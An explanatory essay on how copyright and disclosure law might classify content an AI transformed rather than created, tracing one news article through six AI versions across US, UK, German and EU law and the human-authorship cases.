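# How law should classify content that an AI transformed rather than created

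## What does it mean for an AI to transform content rather than create it?

Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound and video, can create new material from an instruction, such as a request for a poem about rain. They can also transform existing material, for example by translating a letter into Spanish, summarizing a long report in five lines, or changing the sky in a photograph. Copyright law has long had names for works made out of other works ("derivative work" in the United States, "adaptation" in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty). Transparency laws, which are much newer, include the EU's AI Act, whose duties to disclose AI content have applied since August 2026. The Act distinguishes content that an AI generated or manipulated from content that it only helped to edit.

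An AI produces transformed content by changing a particular existing item that a user supplied or the system fetched, and generated content by working from instructions alone. "Transformed" is an umbrella term that no statute defines. It is easily confused with "transformative use" in American fair use law, which concerns whether a use has a new purpose or character. An AI summary is transformed content even if a court would not find the use transformative.

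### One article in six versions

Suppose a local newspaper runs a 400-word article reporting that the town council has voted to close the swimming pool. An AI system then produces:

- (a) a copy with the grammar corrected;
- (b) a translation into Spanish;
- (c) a 60-word summary;
- (d) a rewrite in the style of a famous novelist;
- (e) an audio version, dubbed into Spanish in a clone of the reporter's voice;
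- (f) a new article about the vote, from a one-line prompt and without the reporter's text.

Newspapers already publish articles produced with AI. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 papers through a detector called Pangram, which flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-written. The share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation under 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Among articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, it was 31%. The team checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 7 disclosed any AI use. Because the detector works from the finished text, the team could not tell what the AI had done in articles flagged as a mixture of human and machine writing. It might have drafted half the piece or tidied the reporter's draft.

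### How a language model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training, illustrates this with the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. After "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", most people would guess "foolishness". The system picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, puts 50 tokens at roughly 37 words, so generating a 400-word article takes about 540 rounds.

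The system computes the probabilities first, then picks a token in a separate step. It can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likelier tokens. With random drawing, the same request can produce two different translations.

Write *c* for the text the model starts from, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens it adds. At step *t* the model computes

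p(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given everything so far. For the translation (b), *c* is an instruction to translate followed by the reporter's 400 words. The model produces a first Spanish word, then a second given the English article and the first Spanish word, and so on to the end. There is never a half-converted text, part English and part Spanish, that the system works its way through. For the summary (c), *c* is the same article with a different instruction, which makes words about the vote and its date likely, and makes it likely that the text stops after sixty words or so. The model does not cut sentences out of the original. For the new article (f), *c* is one line. The probabilities then depend on that line and on the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, so the article may well contain a plausible vote count and a plausible quotation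 from the mayor that the model has made up.

A language model transforms text by the same process it uses to create it, and only the context it is given differs. As Karbasi (2026) writes in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, "The task changes because the conditioning context changes". Early large models could translate English into French from a prompt alone, with no separate training for translation. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that OpenAI and Anthropic advertise their models for summaries and translations as well as lesson plans and rap lyrics. The same account applies to most other major models, since next-token training has stayed consistent across them, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026).

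Even when it only corrects grammar, a language model working without special tools writes out the whole article again, whereas a human copy editor might change three words and leave the rest alone. The model's version resembles the original because at nearly every step the article's own next word is by far the most probable. In a simpler example from Cooper, a chatbot told to repeat the first sentence of a Harry Potter novel does so by copying it from the prompt.

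An AI that edits a document by writing it all out again can introduce errors. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models chains of twenty editing tasks on documents from 52 professional fields. The tasks came in pairs that cancel out (split an accounting ledger into files by category, then merge the files back), so a perfect editor would finish with the original document. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost about 25% of the content on average, and 3% to 6% after the first pair alone. These tasks are far harder than fixing commas, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures don't show how many errors to expect in proofreading. The more telling result is that four models given tools for targeted changes still tended to write out whole files, and did 6% worse on average than without them.

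### Retrieval

A chatbot with a search engine can turn a one-line prompt into a request about somebody's article through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents before answering. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of a question about the 2024 Emmy awards. The assistant Claude writes search queries, the system sends them to a search engine and pulls the full text of the top results, from CBS, Billboard and others, and Claude answers with that text as extra context. *R³AG* (2026), a paper on choosing between search tools, describes a standard arrangement in which software joins the top five documents to the question and tells the model to answer from them. With retrieval off, the software tells the model to answer from its own knowledge. In the formula, retrieval only makes *c* longer.

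The new article (f) can turn out to be a transformation of an existing one. If a resident asks a chatbot to write up the council's vote with search switched off, the model has only the prompt and its weights. With search on, the system may well find the reporter's article, and the answer is then an abridgment or rewrite of it, like the summary (c), even though the resident never saw the original and may not know it exists. The definition of transformed content therefore has to include items that the system fetched. The Copyright Office treats retrieval separately from training. One reason, according to *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, the law firm Sidley's summary of the Office's report, is that retrieval is less likely to count as transformative use when the outputs summarise or abridge the works.

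### Pictures and voices

Many image generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to pictures and train the model to predict the noise, so that the system can subtract it. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, using a caption to guide the result.

The system can edit a picture by starting the noise-removal process partway through. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to an existing image x to get x + σ(t₀)·z, where z is random and σ grows with t₀, then runs the ordinary noise-removal process from there. At t₀ = 0 the output is the input picture, and at t₀ = 1 it is a random new image. For turning rough colour strokes into realistic pictures, values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well; higher values made the results more realistic but less faithful to the strokes. A user can also mask off an area so that the system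 regenerates one part and keeps the rest. A photograph of the swimming pool should come out recognisably the same at a low t₀, and perhaps only its layout would survive at a high one, but no value of t₀ marks where editing ends.

Newer AI image editors take a source image and a written instruction. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 kinds of edit, from removing an object or repairing blur to restyling the entire picture. Some of these editors also generate images from text with the same weights, and *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin, 2026) describes combining the two jobs within a single picture. The three models tested built each image in 50 steps. For six of those steps, the researchers removed the source image and gave the model only a caption of the scene they wanted, then put the source back. Every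 measure of edit quality rose on all three models. On the smallest, one overall score rose from 7.11 to 7.67 out of 10, while a rating of how well the rest of the picture was preserved fell only from 7.65 to 7.57, though pixel-by-pixel measures fell more clearly. Each finished picture was therefore the product of 44 steps of editing and six of generation.

The dubbed version (e) chains several processes together. In *Synthetic Speech, Real Signal* (2026), software transcribes an English recording, a language model translates the transcript into Japanese, and a cloning model speaks the Japanese, using the original recording as a guide to the voice. *Avatar V* (2026) describes a system that needs as little as ten seconds of someone's speech and generates new speech by predicting a sequence of audio tokens, or bits of sound, the way a language model predicts words. Dubbing a video also constrains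 the timing, so in *X-Dubbing*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained their translator to favor scripts that fit the original speaker's pauses and lip movements. Its choice of words therefore depends on timing as well as meaning. The dubbed article has two sources, the reporter's text and the reporter's voice.

### Why the mechanism cannot supply the legal line

A legislature could write a rule based on the process, such as "any text that a language model produced". The rule would be clear, but it would put the grammar-corrected copy (a) and the new article (f) in the same class, because the model wrote every word of both. Worse, it would treat (a) differently from an identical copy made by an editing tool that changed only three words in place.

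A better test is whether an existing work was among the inputs, and the definition of transformed content relies on it. Used alone, though, this test can misclassify content in both directions. Someone can paste in the council article and ask for a poem about swimming, and the poem may use nothing from the article. A model can also reproduce a work that nobody supplied, because models memorise some of their training text. Cooper and colleagues extracted an entire Harry Potter book of more than 300 pages, nearly word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The Copyright Office cites a model that had memorised at least 1% of a training set of over 200 million documents. Duplicates in the training data make memorisation more likely, so a model probably won't reproduce a single small-town article from memory, but the risk is higher for a story that hundreds of sites reprinted.

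It can be hard to establish where the words in an AI's output came from. Cooper mainly criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models (models given some further training) could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The study's headline measure counted matches as short as five words, where the usual minimum is 50 tokens. Its prompts also contained detailed summaries about half as long as the target passages, so some of the matching words may have come from the prompt. That objection matters a great deal for judging what the model has memorised. A publisher comparing the output with the book sees the same overlap either way, though the source of the words may affect who is legally responsible for them. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) points out that whether a system's creator is secondarily liable, meaning liable for a user's infringement,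 can depend on the user's prompts.

Detection software does not settle the matter either. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, then ran the detector on the translations. Although the model had chosen every word of them, the detector gave them the same label as the English originals 83.2% of the time. When the label changed, it mostly changed towards "human".

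What does separate the six versions is how much of a particular input survives in the output, and which part of it.

| Version | Input to the model | What survives of the reporter's work |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Corrected copy | Instruction and article | Nearly every word |
| (b) Translation | Instruction and article | Meaning, order and detail; almost none of the words |
| (c) Summary | Instruction and article | The main facts, perhaps a phrase or two |
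| (d) Novelist's style | Instruction and article | The facts, perhaps the structure |
| (e) Dubbed audio | Translated script and a voice recording | Meaning, order and detail, and the sound of the reporter's voice |
| (f) New article | One line | Nothing, unless the system retrieved or memorised the article |

Whether the source's wording or its meaning matters more depends on the purpose of the law. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) restates the rule that copyright protects expression but not ideas, facts or styles. A court comparing the summary with the article would therefore look for the reporter's expression and ignore the fact that the pool is closing. Disclosure rules serve readers, who may care more about whether a machine altered the meaning. The corrected copy is close to its source in both wording and meaning. The translation keeps the meaning but replaces the words,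 which is much of the reason lawyers find it hard to classify.

The line between transforming content and creating it is blurry. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) describes the boundary between copying and not copying as subtle, dependent on context and often ambiguous. A record of what went into the model is clearer and worth keeping. A court can use it to identify which earlier work to compare with the output, though someone still has to make the comparison.

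### Four questions about each version

Asking whether an AI version is legal raises at least four separate questions, and their answers can differ.

Translating the article would normally require permission from whoever holds its copyright, so a newspaper that owns its reporter's copy can translate it freely, but a rival site cannot assume it may do the same. The novelist in (d) has no copyright in a style as such. The dubbed version (e) may also require the reporter's own permission, because a voice can fall under the right of publicity, which Lee and colleagues treat as closely related to copyright.

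Copyright in the United States and many other countries requires a human author, so the newspaper could have every permission it needs and still have no separate copyright in the Spanish wording. It would then have to rely on its rights in the English original.

Any duty to disclose the use of AI protects the audience, so a publisher that owns the article is still bound by it. Conversely, a human translator who never asked permission has a copyright problem but no AI use to disclose.

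Must the publisher credit the source? Readers can't learn from a notice reading "translated with AI" who sat through the council meeting, or from the reporter's byline that a machine chose the words. When the AI writes the new article (f) with search switched off, there may be no source to credit. Readers of that version would most want a source, because nobody can say where the vote count came from.

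## How does copyright law define a work made from another work?

Someone who translates a novel needs the novelist's permission because the novelist controls versions that other people make as well as exact copies. Anyone who makes a version with that permission owns a new copyright, limited to what they added.

Article 8 of the Berne Convention gives authors the exclusive right to make and authorise translations for as long as their rights in the original last. (In 1853 an American court, in Stowe v. Thomas, had found that an unauthorised German translation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* did not infringe copyright.) Article 12 gives authors control over "adaptations, arrangements and other alterations of their works". Article 2(3) protects translations and adaptations as original works, "without prejudice to the copyright in the original". Anyone who wants to reprint a translated novel while both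 copyrights last therefore needs permission from both the translator and the novelist.

The Convention does not define "adaptation", and it sets no minimum for how much of the earlier work a version must keep before Article 12 applies. Each country has had to decide both questions for itself.

### National definitions

The American category of derivative work is the broadest. Section 101 of the Copyright Act, printed in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, defines it as any work "based upon one or more preexisting works". The section's examples include translations, musical arrangements, film versions, art reproductions, abridgments and condensations, and the list ends with "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". Editorial revisions and annotations also count, but only if together they amount to an original work of authorship. Correcting a few commas therefore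 does not make a derivative work, though the corrected text still needs permission because it is a copy. Section 106(2) gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to "prepare" derivative works, so making one can infringe even if nobody publishes it.

Read literally, "based upon" would cover a large share of everything ever written, but a derivative work infringes only if it takes enough protected expression, just as a copy does. In Litchfield v. Spielberg (1984), a playwright argued that she did not need to show substantial similarity between her musical and the film *E.T.* because the film was a derivative work. A federal appeals court rejected the argument.

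British law defines an adaptation by a closed list. Under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, making an adaptation requires the copyright owner's licence, but section 21 limits this right to literary, dramatic and musical works. For a literary work, "adaptation" means a translation, a conversion into a play (or from a play into prose), or a version that tells the story mainly in pictures, like a comic strip. For music, it means an arrangement or transcription, and software and databases have their own short definitions. The list does not include summaries or rewrites in another style. The adaptation right doesn't cover photographs, so a British photographer who objects to an AI-edited version of a picture has to argue that the new image copies a substantial part of the old one.

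Germany has no such list. Its statute, available in English as the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965), requires the author's consent before anyone publishes or exploits an adaptation or "other transformation" (section 23). Consent is not needed if the new work keeps "sufficient distance" from the old one. Parliament added that phrase in 2021, when it repealed section 24 on "free use". Under section 24, courts asked whether the borrowed features faded behind the new work's own character.

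German law also requires consent at a later stage than American law does. Section 23 lets people make an adaptation without consent as long as they keep it private, except for films, buildings, databases and a few other cases. Under that section, a German can have a chatbot translate the council article for personal reading without consent, but an American who does the same has prepared a derivative work and must rely on fair use, the American defence for some unauthorised uses.

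The European Union has harmonised adaptation rights for software and databases but has no general adaptation right, so its Court of Justice (CJEU) uses the reproduction right instead. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), written to advise the Court before it rules, quotes the directive as covering reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". At EU level, a complaint that somebody reworked a text too closely therefore becomes a complaint that they copied part of it.

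### What the second author owns

Under section 103(b) of the American Act, the copyright in a derivative work covers only the material its author contributed. Suppose the reporter's article contains two of the sentences below, and a columnist publishes an expanded version with the newspaper's permission.

| Sentence in the columnist's version | Words | Written by | What the columnist owns |
|---|---|---|---|
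| "The council voted 6–5 on Tuesday evening to close the Mill Road pool." | 13 | The reporter, except "evening" | Nothing |
| "Nobody in the public seats clapped, and nobody left." | 9 | The reporter | Nothing |
| "Three generations of one family sat in the front row, holding their old swimming badges like tickets for a train that had gone." | 23 | The columnist | The whole sentence |

The columnist wrote 24 of the 45 words and owns a copyright in 23 of them, since one routine word is too little to protect. Another site needs the columnist's permission to use only the part about swimming badges, the newspaper's permission to use the part about silent public seats, and permission from both to use the whole passage. It can probably use the first sentence without permission, because that sentence states a fact in nearly the only words available.

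The registration form follows the same logic. *Copyright in Derivative Works and Compilations*, a U.S. Copyright Office guide for applicants, gives the example of a two-act play expanded to three acts. The applicant lists the existing text as "material excluded" and the third act as the new material. The guide also says that making a new version does not extend the old work's protection. American copyright in recent works lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. If the original playwright wrote the play in 1980 and died in 1990, and the author of the third act dies in 2040, the first two acts enter the public domain at the end of 2060 and the third at the end of 2110. In the fifty years between, anybody could stage the first two acts but would need permission to stage the third.

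Counting words cannot separate a translator's contribution from the original author's. In a Spanish translation of a news report, every word is the translator's, but nearly every sentence also carries the reporter's choices of detail and order. This overlap matters most when the translator did not have permission. The US Copyright Office explains that protection does not extend to any part of a work that uses copyrighted material unlawfully, which in an unauthorised translation is likely to be all of it. Section 3 of the German Copyright Act protects translations that are the translator's own intellectual creation, without prejudice to the original, and does not require that the original was used lawfully.

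EU law likewise limits the second author to their own contribution. In Institutul G. Călinescu, the Court of Justice applied this limit to a scholarly edition that reconstructed an existing text. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Reconstructing the Author, Not Re-Privatising the Text*, copyright can protect the editor's creative choices, such as picking among plausible readings of an ambiguous manuscript, but expertise and labour alone are not enough. These rules all assume a human second author, and whether anyone owns what an AI adds is a separate question.

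### What stays free, and how much is too much

Copyright does not protect facts, such as a council's vote to close a pool. Article 2(8) of the Berne Convention excludes "news of the day" and miscellaneous facts that are mere items of press information, although the wording of a news story can still be protected. In the United States, section 102(b) excludes ideas, methods and concepts, and the explanatory note printed with it on govinfo describes the distinction between expression and idea as unchanged. The WIPO Copyright Treaty (1996) applies the same principle to databases, where protection for the selection and arrangement does not extend to the data. Courts generally treat an author's style as an unprotected idea.

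The boundary between idea and expression is a matter of degree. In Nichols v. Universal Pictures (1930), Judge Learned Hand described how a reader can strip incidents out of a play to get ever more general accounts of it, until little remains but its subject. Somewhere along the way protection stops, and Hand thought that nobody could ever fix the exact point. For the council article, the descriptions might run as follows:

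1. The reporter's exact sentences.
2. The article's design: it opens on the silent public seats, goes back through sixty years of swimming lessons, and gives the vote last.
3. The theme that a town is losing something it shared.
4. The fact that a council closed a pool.

Copyright protects an article's sentences, apart from bare statements of fact, but not its theme or facts. Lawyers would argue over its design, which falls between these levels. A machine that rewrites the article in new words replaces the sentences but may leave the design intact, so arguments about summaries and restyled texts often concern the design.

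Under US law, a plaintiff must show both that the defendant copied the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Lee and colleagues treat these as separate stages of a lawsuit. A log of the model's prompt helps prove copying but not substantial similarity, which depends on how much protected expression reached the output. Some courts filter out unprotected material and compare what is left, while others ask whether an ordinary observer would find the works alike in overall concept and feel.

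Copyright law sets no number of words that anyone may safely copy. In Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises (1985), a magazine published about 300 words from former President Ford's unpublished memoir of some 200,000 words. The Supreme Court rejected the magazine's fair use defence, partly because the passages were the heart of the book. British judges, who ask whether a defendant took a "substantial part", also look at quality more than quantity. The CJEU held in Infopaq (2009) that even an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article could count as reproduction in part, if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation.

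The Court added to that test on 4 December 2025, in two joined cases about dining tables and a shelving system. The new question is whether "creative elements of the protected work have been reproduced in a recognisable manner", according to the press release, CJEU's *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025). The overall visual impression and the earlier work's degree of originality are irrelevant. An American court that relies on overall feel might therefore decide the same dispute differently. British courts do not have to follow the ruling, and Mishcon de Reya's *Have the copyright tables turned* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes it as a reminder of how far British and EU law have diverged since Brexit.

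In Mio/konektra, the CJEU did not say to whom borrowed features must be recognisable, as Rosati (2025) points out in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*. An interior designer would spot borrowed features in a table that most buyers would miss, and Rosati expects the test to produce "endless chaos". Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art* adds that the test comes from Pelham, a case about sampling a sound recording. The right in a recording protects the producer's investment and requires no originality, so the article finds no good reason to apply that right's infringement test to authors' works.

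The second Pelham judgment, delivered on 14 April 2026, may provide a partial answer. It concerned pastiche, an exception that allows some borrowing. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Pelham II and the notion of "pastiche"*, the Court held that it is enough if a person familiar with the earlier work can recognise the pastiche. *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, suggests that the judgment may also help to clarify recognisability in infringement cases. This is an inference, because the Court was deciding when an exception applies. Meanwhile, a Düsseldorf court has tried to fit the furniture test to older German case law in a dispute over the Fender Stratocaster guitar, as Mondaq's *The Fender Stratocaster before the Regional Court of Düsseldorf* reports.

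The EU's first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice, Like Company v Google, raises the same issue for chatbot answers. The claimant, a Hungarian website operator, relies on the press publishers' right, which is separate from copyright and narrower. Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November 2026 that this right protects the form of a news article but not its facts. CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his view that an answer may infringe if it recognisably reuses that form to the point where the user no longer needs the original. In his view, it also matters whether the chatbot got around a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article. Requiring the answer to replace the original goes beyond the furniture test, which concerns only recognisable creative elements. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

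The publisher's example was a story about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to Rijo (2026), *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Google's chatbot was asked to summarise the story and described a pool 25 by 15 metres and 5 metres deep, which the article never mentioned. Szpunar thought the example probably did not infringe, but he rejected the idea that paraphrasing alone prevents an answer from infringing.

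### "Transformed" and "transformative"

Section 101 covers any form in which a work may be "transformed", and a transformed work falls within the owner's exclusive rights. The word "transformative" has nearly the opposite effect when American judges decide fair use, because a transformative purpose helps to excuse someone who used the work without permission.

The first of the four fair use factors is the purpose and character of the use. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994), a case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court asked whether the new work added something with a further purpose or different character, altering the original with new expression, meaning or message. Lower courts then gave great weight to new meaning. But a film of a novel has plenty of new meaning, as do most sequels and stage versions, so if new meaning were enough for fair use, the right to prepare derivative works would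 protect very little.

The Supreme Court considered what makes a use transformative in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and in 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid $400 to use the photograph once as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made further versions without telling her. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to run one of these, an orange silkscreen, on the cover of a commemorative issue, and Goldsmith received nothing. The Court ruled 7–2 that the first fair-use factor favoured Goldsmith, because in that use the silkscreen served substantially the same purpose as her photograph, as a portrait of Prince for magazine stories about him. The majority reasoned that a transformative use must transform the original more than an ordinary derivative work does. In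 dissent, Justice Elena Kagan objected that the majority had made Warhol's artistic contribution almost irrelevant, and that artists have always built on earlier work.

The ruling concerned only one licence and one of the four fair use factors, and it left open whether hanging the silkscreen in a museum would be fair. But after it, a defendant can no longer just point to differences in the new work and must also explain why this use needed somebody else's work.

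Appeals courts have mostly followed that lead. In Hachette v. Internet Archive (2024), the Second Circuit held that scanning printed books and lending them as e-books was not transformative, because readers used the e-books exactly as they would the originals. The judges worried that ruling otherwise would eliminate the right to derivative works. In Romanova v. Amilus (2025), the same court reversed a ruling for a website that had republished a photograph, and stressed that a defendant needs a justification for copying, such as commenting on the original. But defendants can still win by arguing that their use is transformative. In Keck v. Mix Creative Learning Center (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that selling art kits that used an artist's pictures to teach children was fair use.

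A Spanish translation of the council article changes nearly every word but gives readers the same news, so it is a clear case of a transformed work with no transformative purpose. A search engine's thumbnail of the pool photograph changes only its size, but American courts have called such thumbnails transformative because they help people find pictures.

### The six versions under three laws

Suppose that a rival site publishes each version of the council article without permission, and leave fair use and the other exceptions aside.

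| Version | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Corrected copy | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| (b) Translation | Derivative work, named in the statute | Adaptation, named in the statute | Adaptation |
| (c) Summary | Derivative work if it keeps enough protected expression | Never an adaptation; infringes if it copies a substantial part | Needs consent unless it keeps sufficient distance |
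| (d) Novelist's style | As for the summary | As for the summary | As for the summary |
| (e) Dubbed audio | Derivative work, because of the translation | Adaptation, because of the translation | Adaptation, because of the translation |
| (f) New article | Free, unless the system retrieved or memorised the reporter's article and reused its expression | As in the United States | As in the United States |

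The three laws differ most over the summary and the restyled text, though the difference is partly in terminology. An American judge might call a close summary an abridgment, while a British judge might find that it copies a substantial part of the story, but both would look for the reporter's expression. English courts once treated a "fair abridgment" as a new work. A 60-word summary of a news story is likely to be mostly facts, and if it gives only the vote, the date and the name of the pool, it is probably free to use in all three countries.

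### A rule between owners

Derivative work law determines who needs whose permission and who owns which part of the result, but it does little to show readers who made each part. Publishers once had to print a copyright notice on American works, and the notice could separate the layers, as in this example from the Copyright Office's guide: "© 1941 John Doe; introduction © 2008 Mary Smith". Notices have been optional since 1 March 1989. Anyone registering a derivative work still has to describe the old and new material, but few readers will look up that government record. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention gives authors a right to claim authorship of their work, but they can choose not to use it.

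Copyright law does not require a newspaper to tell readers that a machine translated, rewrote or shortened one of its own articles, and it does not penalise mistakes. A reader of the dolphin summary would most want to know that the pool did not exist. In a copyright dispute, the invented pool could only help the defendant, because it was not copied from the article.

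## Who is the author of a text or image that an AI transformed?

A translator or editor can own what they add to someone else's work. When an AI does the translating or editing, nobody owns the additions under American law, because only a human can be an author. People who use AI can still own what they contribute themselves, and most disputes are about how much that is.

### The human authorship rule

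In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he named the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as the sole author and himself as the owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused. A federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, and an appeals court did the same in 2025, holding in Thaler v. Perlmutter that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being".

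The Office sets out the judges' reasoning in *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief in a later case. The length of copyright normally depends on when the author dies, an author's widow or children can exercise certain rights afterwards, and applicants have to give the author's nationality or domicile, rules that make no sense for software. Courts had already rejected claims involving a monkey's photographs and a wildflower garden. In a case about a book of supposed divine messages, the court protected only people's selection and arrangement of the messages.

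Thaler asked the Supreme Court whether copyright can cover AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (Artificial Inventor Project, *Thaler v Perlmutter*). The Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal ended Thaler's case but set no precedent. Because Thaler said that the machine had made the picture on its own, the courts never had to decide how much a person must contribute to count as an author.

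### What counts as a human contribution

For the U.S. Copyright Office, the basic question is which expressive parts of the finished work a person determined (*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2*, January 2025). Courts can disagree, but the Office applies this view when deciding what to register.

Using AI as an assistive tool does not affect copyright. Film studios can make an actor look younger with AI and still own the film, and a novelist who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes the book herself owns all of it. Whether AI counts as an assistive tool depends on how somebody uses it, since one writer could use a chatbot for help and another could have the same chatbot do the writing.

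Prompts alone do not make someone an author, however detailed they are. The Office compares the person writing them to someone who commissions a sculpture. In a dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 1989, an organisation had thought up a sculpture and given the artist detailed suggestions. These were only ideas, and the artist was an author because he had turned them into a sculpture. In a 1991 case, a court sided with a man who had told a printer exactly how to combine a set of maps, because the printer just carried out his instructions.

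As an example, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression. The picture also showed a human hand holding the newspaper, which the prompt had not requested. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. Newer image models probably make fewer mistakes like the hand, but the model still determines the pose if the user doesn't. Users of some systems can fix a setting called a seed and get nearly the same picture every time, but this gives them no more control over the pose. The Office says that control matters more than predictability, and it left open the possibility that prompts will one day give users enough control.

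The answer changes when users put their own work into the system. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses, gave the drawing to an image generator, and asked for a photorealistic cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The output, *Rose Enigma*, kept the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems. The Office registered only the parts of the drawing that remained "clearly perceptible" in the output. Kashtanova gave up any claim to the realistic lips, the lighting and the shadows.

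Text works the same way, at least in simple cases. The Office mentions a writer who uploads a first-person story and has a system convert it to the third person. Suppose the story begins:

- Original: "I walked down to the pool. My sister was already in the water."
- AI version: "She walked down to the pool. Her sister was already in the water."

The model wrote out all 13 words, but 11 of them are the writer's, in the writer's order, so the writer's copyright covers the new version too. The Office looks at what survives in the output, so it doesn't matter that a language model produces every word afresh. The writer gains no new rights, since copyright already covered those 11 words in the original. If the user had uploaded somebody else's story, the surviving expression would belong to that person.

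The test is much harder to apply when the model replaces the words. An AI summary of someone's own essay may keep the order of the argument and the choice of examples without keeping any of its sentences. Those elements might still be perceptible, since copyright can protect structure. But the registration for *Rose Enigma* covers only "unaltered" human authorship that is "separable" from the machine's. That wording suits a drawing underneath some rendering, and it would leave the essayist with little to claim in the summary. In 2023 the Office refused to register a photograph that an AI had repainted in the style of Van Gogh. It later distinguished that picture from *Rose Enigma* because the photograph was not clearly visible in the result.

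People can also hold copyright in their later work on AI-generated material. Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* combined their own text with images generated with Midjourney. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the images. An arrangement of only two or three items is generally too slight to register.

Midjourney also lets users mark one region of a picture and regenerate it with a new prompt, such as one that turns a meadow trail into a stream. The Office thinks tools like this can give users enough control over the selection and placement of elements, depending on the case. This is in some tension with its view of prompts, since the model still draws the stream. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to say that the user may own the choice of where the stream goes, if that choice is creative enough, but not the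 drawing of it.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen, whose picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won an art award at a state fair, has gone to court to challenge the Office's view of prompts. He told the Office that he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, so he had at least 2,496 to choose from. He picked one, generated variations of it, chose among those, retouched the result in Photoshop, and enlarged it.

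The Office thought the retouching added new creative authorship. It offered to consider registering the picture if Allen's claim excluded the image Midjourney had made, and refused registration when he declined.

Allen argues that artists have always benefited from luck and can adopt an accident as their own. He relies on a 1951 decision about engravings, in which the judges remarked that an engraver startled by thunder might make an accidental variation and then claim copyright in it. The Office replies that the engraver's slip is still the engraver's own work, whereas Midjourney produced the images that Allen chose from. Allen has conceded that picking up a shell on the beach may not make someone its owner. In August 2025 he also compared using AI to using a camera, according to Law360's page tracking *Allen v. Perlmutter*. But the copyright in a photograph comes from choices the photographer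 makes, such as the angle, the moment and the exposure.

Both sides have asked the federal court in Colorado to decide the case without a trial, Allen in August 2025 and the Office in January 2026. Law360 listed no ruling as of June 2026.

### The duty to disclose AI material

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) already requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what a person contributed, a duty that rests on copyright's own categories. Applicants must exclude any AI-generated content that is more than *de minimis*, or trivial. A newspaper registering an article with an AI-written sidebar would claim the article's text and enter something like "sidebar generated by artificial intelligence" under "Material Excluded". Applicants who are unsure can state that the work contains AI material, and the Office will follow up.

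Anyone who did not disclose AI material in an earlier application is supposed to correct it. The Office may cancel a registration if the applicant omitted essential information. A court may disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the application had it known.

The Office promised further registration guidance in 2025, along with an update to its manual of practices. As of February 2026, its web page *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* still listed no registration guidance newer than the 2023 document.

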